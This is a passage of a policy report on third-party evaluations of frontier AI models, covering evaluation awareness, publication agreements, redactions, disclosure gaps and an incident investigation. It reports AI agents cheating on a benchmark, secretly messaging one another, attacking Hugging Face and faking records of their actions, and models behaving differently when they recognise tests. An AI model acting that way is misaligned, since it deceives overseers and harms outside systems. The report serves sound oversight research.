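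Apollo's strongest argument is for equal access, because Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and an outsider without the same tool cannot check the result. Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Meta ran a follow-up after Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. But Meta was checking its own model, and it conceded that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

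Developers will probably object mainly on security grounds, since steering is a limited form of the access the RUSI task force considered riskiest. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to others. A developer could also host the tools itself and return only probe scores and answers, but evaluators would then have to trust it to run the tools correctly.

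The more serious objection is that the tools may be unreliable, since unreliable results would not justify much security risk. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pressed for detail, the models confidently made it up. In some apparent successes, the models were paraphrasing nearby text, which an evaluator could have read without special access.

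Researchers also struggle to tell when a tool is right, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. They often rely on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one designed to print an otherwise meaningless marker whenever it recognises a test, so researchers can check other detectors against it. But Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can confirm a model organism is lying only if they can already detect the lie, so they cannot confirm the best-hidden lies. They conclude that current detectors may help as one tool among several but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

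These weaknesses make white-box access less valuable today than Apollo suggests, but they are also a reason to give outsiders some access. Developers already publish interpretability results about their own closed models, and outsiders cannot find errors like the one in Apollo's code unless they can repeat the work.

### Effect on published verdicts

Interpretability does not seem to have reversed the verdict of any published evaluation of a frontier model. The closest cases come from Anthropic. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described how Anthropic had suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5 features with names such as "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more, which showed that the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable.

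For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again measured unverbalised awareness of being tested and suppressed the model's internal representations of it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then cooperated more with human misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rate of misaligned behaviour remained below the normal rates of its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This is useful evidence because the check could have overturned the favourable comparison with those models, though its strength depends on which directions Anthropic chose to suppress.

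*AI safety at the frontier* reports that Anthropic's natural language autoencoder helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to badly formed training data during the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. The tool also indicated rates of test awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Because it indicated the same awareness in about 4% of ordinary conversations, rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence that the model recognized a test.

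Evaluation awareness has changed what outside testers are willing to conclude, but they mostly found it by reading the chain of thought. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed evaluation awareness and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that a lack of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the awareness findings into account.

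Real incidents have had more influence than internal measurements. Anthropic said it raised its misalignment risk rating in August 2026 because it was more uncertain after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

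## Agreeing what may be published

Evaluators who work with a developer's unreleased models or internal records can publish only what their agreement with the developer allows. They should settle the terms before the work begins, when nobody yet knows whether the results will embarrass the developer. After a bad result, the two sides will argue over anything the agreement left open, and the developer can usually win by hinting that it may refuse access next time.

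### The terms and what they cost

The evaluator first needs to know who has the final say over the text. If the company must approve the whole report, it can delay a report it dislikes or bargain over the wording, and readers cannot tell which sentences were negotiated. But an evaluator that refuses any company approval will probably get less access, because the company then cannot keep trade secrets out of print. A sensible compromise is for the company to approve the release of particular non-public facts while the evaluator alone decides what to conclude from them.

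A right to redact anything confidential is very broad, since nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential, including the bad results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a similar protection, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which leaves readers to take the conclusion on trust.

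Evaluators can mark each redaction, which shows readers where something is missing but may also hint at what it was. A general statement on whether the redactions matter reveals less, but readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Readers need at least that general statement, as METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows. In the public version, Anthropic left out examples that had lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured.

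If the agreement sets no publication date, a company can delay a report by reviewing it slowly. A fixed review period prevents this, although a short one may leave errors in the text. Company comments can also improve a report. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, extending the investigators' time on site from two days to six, so that they could address limitations in earlier drafts. For continuing assessments, *Embedded Assessments* recommends a detailed public report at least every quarter. This matches the default schedule in California's SB 53, which requires developers to report their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use.

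The agreement should also cover what happens if the company withdraws. Companies are more willing to join if they can leave silently, but the evaluator may lose months of work, and readers see results only for the companies that stayed. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and four have serious weaknesses. If three of those four withdraw, the report will show serious weaknesses in one company out of seven (14%) instead of four out of ten (40%). The evaluator could ask for the right to state publicly, in one sentence, that a review began and the company ended it. Companies that leave for harmless reasons, such as a shortage of staff, could say so.

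Once a company shares incident reports or board minutes with an evaluator, a court may be able to compel their disclosure, so the two sides should agree who handles such a demand. *Embedded Assessments* also recommends exceptions to confidentiality that would let individual evaluators report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. METR hired outside lawyers to help it structure and negotiate its 2026 pilot, according to the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). Smaller groups may struggle to afford this, which is a good reason for the field to develop standard contracts.

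### METR's four-company pilot

METR's terms have improved a good deal since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the confidentiality agreements for those tests gave METR no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Some later agreements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for the company's review and approval. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR negotiated agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the public text.

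METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them that the draft was for notice, not approval, but it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

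This order gave METR's conclusions some protection. A company could withdraw silently only until it approved the use of its information. By the time it saw the public draft, it could object to the wording but could no longer threaten to withdraw silently.

The report opens with a redaction statement. METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. It flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It also acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it did not flag these. The statement is therefore useful to a reader who shares METR's question and trusts its judgement, but less so to someone with a different question, such as how the four companies' monitoring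 compares.

Readers also cannot tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot and left. METR's staff would probably not tell them, since its confidentiality policy covers relationships with developers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

METR openly acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies was part of the reason for the silent exit, the few contested redactions, the lack of comparisons and the decision to drop some unflattering claims that were weak or marginal. One reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

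METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat, and said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. This defence is fairly persuasive for the main conclusion. Any careful editor would cut a claim that is weakly supported and beside the point, and the companies had more to fear from the finding that their agents could plausibly start rogue deployments than from most of the details METR left out. But readers cannot check whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that made the companies look good.

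The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or an engineer deciding where to work, would want to know which of the four had the worst safeguards. METR's caution is understandable, because the company it ranked last might well refuse to take part again. But if every assessor follows the same policy, outsiders may be unable to tell companies with poor safeguards from those with better ones.

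METR now publishes general principles for working with AI companies, which it describes in its profile as the current basis for such engagements. It calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority. Public principles can help a small group negotiate, because it can point to a rule that it applies to every company. They do not bind the company, though, so the group still has to get the important ones into the contract.

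### AEF-1 and OpenAI's guide

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard limits redactions more strictly than METR's pilot. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see each report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also states which versions of a model it could test and whether that access was sufficient.

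SecureBio has added some practices of its own. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes a separate report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's account of its findings. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published ten days after METR's report, gives a developer's view and is mostly about whether a result is correct. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards, because each needs a different setup. It also wants them to explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. As an example, it cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated time horizon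 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and discounted successes that came from exploiting the test.

This is good advice, and some of it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, since stronger elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. But OpenAI does not specify who approves a report or how evaluators should stay independent. It asks for details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without saying who decides whether a concern is justified.

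| Question | METR's pilot | AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it | OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the conclusions? | METR | The evaluator | No rule |
| What may the company remove? | Any non-public information about itself | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results as such | Not specified |
| What do readers learn about redactions? | Whether METR considered them important to its conclusions | Whether they materially affect the conclusions | No rule |
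| Can developers pay? | No cash, but METR uses free tokens | Yes, if payment does not depend on the results and the evaluator discloses it | No rule |
| How much detail about the test? | Full report with METR's process and evidence | Enough to interpret the results, including settings and access | Detailed list, including budget and validity checks |

OpenAI's guide and AEF-1 complement each other, and an evaluator can reasonably ask a developer to accept both. Meeting AEF-1's requirements on independence doesn't ensure a good test, and an evaluator could follow all of OpenAI's advice while still letting the company approve every sentence. OpenAI's guide also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so it offers less help with assessments like METR's.

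### What readers need in order to judge a report

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of the background information that should accompany an evaluation. The list covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They can add the information to an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

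The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. For each subject, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for thorough information.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
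| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The scores measure only how much a report disclosed. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could score 2 for review. Low marks for access are hard to excuse, because disclosing poor access would have raised them. Only 7 of the 20 reports mentioned access, and none said when its findings would go out of date.

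The results on conflicts of interest are the most embarrassing for independent evaluation. All seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes scored zero. The only three reports that scored above zero came from developers, and these mostly described how the developers had hired people to provide human comparison scores. The survey is now old, and METR and SecureBio disclose considerably more than evaluators did then. Guidance at the time was also little help. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for such disclosures and only 2 called for evaluators to report their access.

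A much larger study suggests that ordinary benchmark results have similar problems. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and applied it to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. When developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

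Few results are independently checked. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported a score, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. These differences may come from different settings rather than errors, but a reader who sees only one score usually can't tell how much it depends on the settings. The tool relies heavily on automated extraction, so it may have missed some public information.

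The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the tool, treats a missing entry as "a claim not made" and does not estimate missing scores. Readers can apply the same rule to a safety report. If evaluators don't say they tested a version without refusals, readers shouldn't assume they did.

Evaluators should also report statistical uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, they could expect a score between about 74% and 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. The range reflects only the chance involved in choosing the questions, so it can't correct for a test that was too easy or a model that cheated.

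Before relying on an evaluation report, a reader should look for:

- the claim that the test supports, and the exact model version, tools and safeguards tested;
- the dates, the computing budget, and any access that the evaluators requested but did not get;
- the uncertainty in the result, and the checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and awareness of the test;
- who chose and paid the evaluators, and their ties to the developer;
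- who could approve or remove text, and whether anything they removed affects the conclusions;
- what would make the findings out of date, such as a new model or looser safeguards.

### Publishing without helping attackers

Even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom should leave some things out. ISED recommends openness by default but lists material that evaluators should withhold, including test questions with dangerous answers and working methods for bypassing safeguards. Evaluators can still explain how they created and checked a dangerous question set, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps write harmless examples in the same style. This usually gives readers enough information to judge whether the test was relevant.

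ISED also suggests preparing different versions for different audiences. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. A government body or another trusted evaluator can receive sensitive material under suitable controls, while the public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker. The evaluator should agree with the developer in advance on who may receive the fuller versions. Otherwise, the developer may object that its confidentiality clause forbids sharing them with anyone.

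A British test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much can safely be published. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated the model's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied the method repeatedly and kept it working over long sessions. OpenAI's guide describes all this without revealing the method. Readers learn that the weakness was broad and that an attacker could automate it, which is most of what they need to judge its severity.

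For other cyber tests, evaluators can usually publish the type of target, the steps the model completed, its success rate and the cost per success. They should hold back working attack code and the details of any unfixed flaw. It is harder to decide about details that would help both attackers and other researchers, such as the prompts that drew out the model's best performance. UK AISI reports that the government evaluators in an international network still regard what to share as an open question.

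Evaluators keep some questions secret to protect the test rather than the public, since leaked questions can end up in a later model's training data. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on tasks that others have seen, which would suggest a leak. It forbids developers to train on any of its tests and gives them only summary statistics, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. Outsiders cannot check the private questions for mistakes, but review by another trusted evaluator would help.

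When a test uncovers a flaw in ordinary software, the evaluator should first tell the software's maintainers. Security researchers normally report such flaws privately and publish the details after a fix, often setting a deadline of about 90 days so that the maintainer cannot delay for ever. The evaluator's contract with an AI developer should explicitly allow this, since the flaw may be in a product that belongs to neither of them. AI companies can also fix reported flaws quickly. While testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

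Flaws in AI models are harder to report because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' products. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers report nothing, partly because they lack legal protection, while others tell only one developer and leave the rest exposed. Researchers also had no shared system for telling everyone affected. The paper proposed a more coordinated process, beginning with a checklist for outside evaluators. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement with one developer might break it by warning that developer's competitors. Before it finds any flaws, the evaluator should ask for permission to share them without revealing the developer's secrets.

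### The dismissals at OpenAI

An agreement between two organisations may not specify what employees can tell the evaluator. This became a public issue in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), there were reports that some of the allegedly shared material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

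OpenAI defended the dismissals a week later (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

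The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said the researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

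These accounts do not settle who was right. A researcher can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still break company policy in what they share. OpenAI also has to enforce some limits, or it will have good reason to give outsiders less access. But until OpenAI gives details, its other employees cannot tell which kind of conversation with METR might get them fired, and the cautious ones will probably say less.

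That would hurt outside assessments even if OpenAI's decision was justified. *Embedded Assessments*, published before the news broke, warned that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or accidentally reveal information outside the agreed scope. Evaluators learn a lot from employees that isn't written down, so their agreements should cover these conversations as well as the final report. The company could give its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss and name someone who can quickly answer questions about the rest. It could also promise not to punish employees for honest mistakes in answering evaluators' questions.

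## Finding and publishing what developers leave out

OpenAI's employees may now tell evaluators less, but outsiders can find many gaps in a developer's reporting using only public documents. This mostly requires careful comparison, and mistakes are easy to make. A score that seems missing may be in another document, and two scores for one model may come from different versions of it.

### How to show that a result is missing

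A research group can start by listing every risk in the system card, with the test, the result and any threshold the developer set. It can then search the developer's other publications, including risk reports, research papers and later editions of the system card, for the missing items. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimated research speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anyone who read only the company's August risk report would have missed that figure.

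The next step is to match the model version, tools, computing budget and scoring. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and its predecessor 0.21. METR had already measured 0.51 for the predecessor. The gap between the two testers' results for the older model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's results, though Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

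Dates also cause false reports of omissions. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, so the absence of an August test is not an omission. Developers also correct their documents, as OpenAI did six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A claim that a document omits something should therefore include the date someone last checked it.

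A gap that survives these checks can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published in another form | A comparison, range or description in place of the score | Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three cyber ranges, without giving its scores |
| Tested but not published | The developer's statement that it ran the test | Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks, but gave no results |
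| Not tested | The developer's statement that nobody ran the test | OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 |
| Unknown | Only the developer's silence | Most gaps, until someone asks |

Developers can have innocent reasons for leaving results out, so a missing result does not prove concealment. A researcher can narrow down the explanation by asking the developer a specific question, such as whether it ran a particular test on a particular version, and allowing reasonable time for a reply. If the developer does not reply, the researcher can still report that a search of named documents, up to a stated date, found no result. The researcher needs a document or a witness to say that the developer hid a bad result.

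### Models whose developers publish little

Outsiders can sometimes fill a gap themselves. In November 2026 METR listed 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them from partnerships with developers. It marked the other three as having no company involvement. These covered DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. (Qwen is the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.)

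All of these are Chinese open-weight models, so METR didn't have to negotiate access terms, and no company reviewed its text. But METR also had no developer to tell it whether its test tasks had leaked into the models' training data.

The reports cover autonomous capabilities, so they don't assess whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. METR's list also has no report on a Chinese model after June 2025, although Chinese companies have since released much stronger models. Lyptus's test of GLM-5 partly fills this gap for cyberattacks.

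### What developers and outsiders each cover

A developer that publishes little on dangerous capabilities may be fairly open about other things. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored reports from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. DeepSeek's own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's and 0.51 for Anthropic's.

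The study covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 overall, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison probably favors third parties, because a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it omitted. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each subject, so a study that ignored bias was unlikely to lower the third-party score for bias. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, rather than how good the evaluation was.

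Developers' own reports on environmental costs became much thinner after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that they could measure these costs but stopped publishing them. In ten interviews with people at developers, one interviewee called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said companies often run evaluations only if these help sell the product, affect business figures or meet a legal requirement. The sample is small and anonymous, but direct evidence of why developers leave information out is rare.

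Outsiders can do little about some gaps except point them out. Only about 15 of the 186 developer reports (8%) covered data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either, because they cannot see whom a company employs or what it pays them. Energy use and training costs are also invisible to outsiders, who depend on developers to publish all of these figures.

The study excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo and the UK institute because they concern other risks. Its results are therefore poor evidence about dangerous capabilities, for which developers themselves run 68% of the tests in system cards, by the count given earlier.

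### Putting developers on the same scale

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. Public trackers run the same tests on many companies' models, including models whose developers published no results for those tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The table shows three of the newest models. The first two result columns give the chance that a single attempt to get around the model's safeguards succeeds, and the last gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

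| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Rates per attempt can look more reassuring than they are, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding after about 12 attempts on Neon and about 49 on Astra. The rates measure how well the safeguards hold, not how useful the answer would be to someone building a weapon.

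Gray Swan sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers worry about unsafe models. Its tracker also includes results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it seems to be scoring its own work alongside everyone else's. Its tie to OpenAI matters most for the table above. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan, and in 2024 he joined OpenAI's board and became chair of its safety and security committee. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests to check because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

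Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. A model that refused everything would score well if the index tested only harmful requests, so the index also rewards answering similar but harmless ones, though it gives more weight to refusals.

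For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. An attacker would meet the same conditions, but a closed model may score better because of the filters around it. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, and the index's supporters include the companies Gray Swan and Goodfire. Industry partners helped identify which harms the index should cover first, and it leaves out manipulation, bias and privacy for now. Because Gray Swan supports the index, agreement between the two trackers is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

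### Claims that go further than the evidence

A developer can publish a test result and still conclude too much from it. METR has examined this problem most closely in Anthropic's argument about automated research, which concerns the possibility that AI takes over so much research and development that progress becomes dangerously fast.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by this route. In a review that May, METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research long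 before it automated all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Some of Anthropic's evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and notes that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave these out.

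The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI in the company's own research at a substantial amount, though still short of "a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement made a borderline estimate look like a clear negative, though it was not false. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

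On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to run the unreleased models and did not run them.

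The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, an increase in the growth rate from 10 to 19 points a year would give a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4, even though recent progress was just as fast.

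Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8, which is below Anthropic's "factor of 2". AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's estimate, which may not apply to messier work.

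Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for policy, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could show competitors how to speed up. That is a good reason, and perhaps even a safety reason, to keep the details from competitors, but a second evaluator could still have checked them under a confidentiality agreement.

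Knowing that a company has the right to redact isn't enough to predict how it will use that right. Anthropic removed nothing from the October misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it could have vetoed the whole review. In November it had narrower rights but used them heavily.

### Investigating an incident

When an incident happens inside a company, outsiders may have no public test to repeat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in detail what outsiders can learn with the developer's help. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another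 in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents' main motive was to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags they were supposed to capture, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They hoped data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a transcript check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

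OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, and let them talk to nine researchers. The first batch contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first batch. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. This showed that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other investigators can use the same check whenever a developer selects the evidence.

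METR could not run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than 100.

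Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the attackers were the same model. The analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the attackers' point of view. One failed to make clear that an attacker had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the attackers' own actions. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

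OpenAI published more than outside researchers did about much of the incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the 91-page report from METR and Redwood. The outside report concentrates on a single week, while OpenAI's covers the period from before the attack to the days after it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers who want a full account have to rely heavily on the company.

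In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted independent investigators to have the kind of access that America's transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. METR called the investigation an excellent precedent, but it has also asked for much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough investigation would need investigators to run the models themselves, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and retrain the models to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

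### When outsiders are wrong

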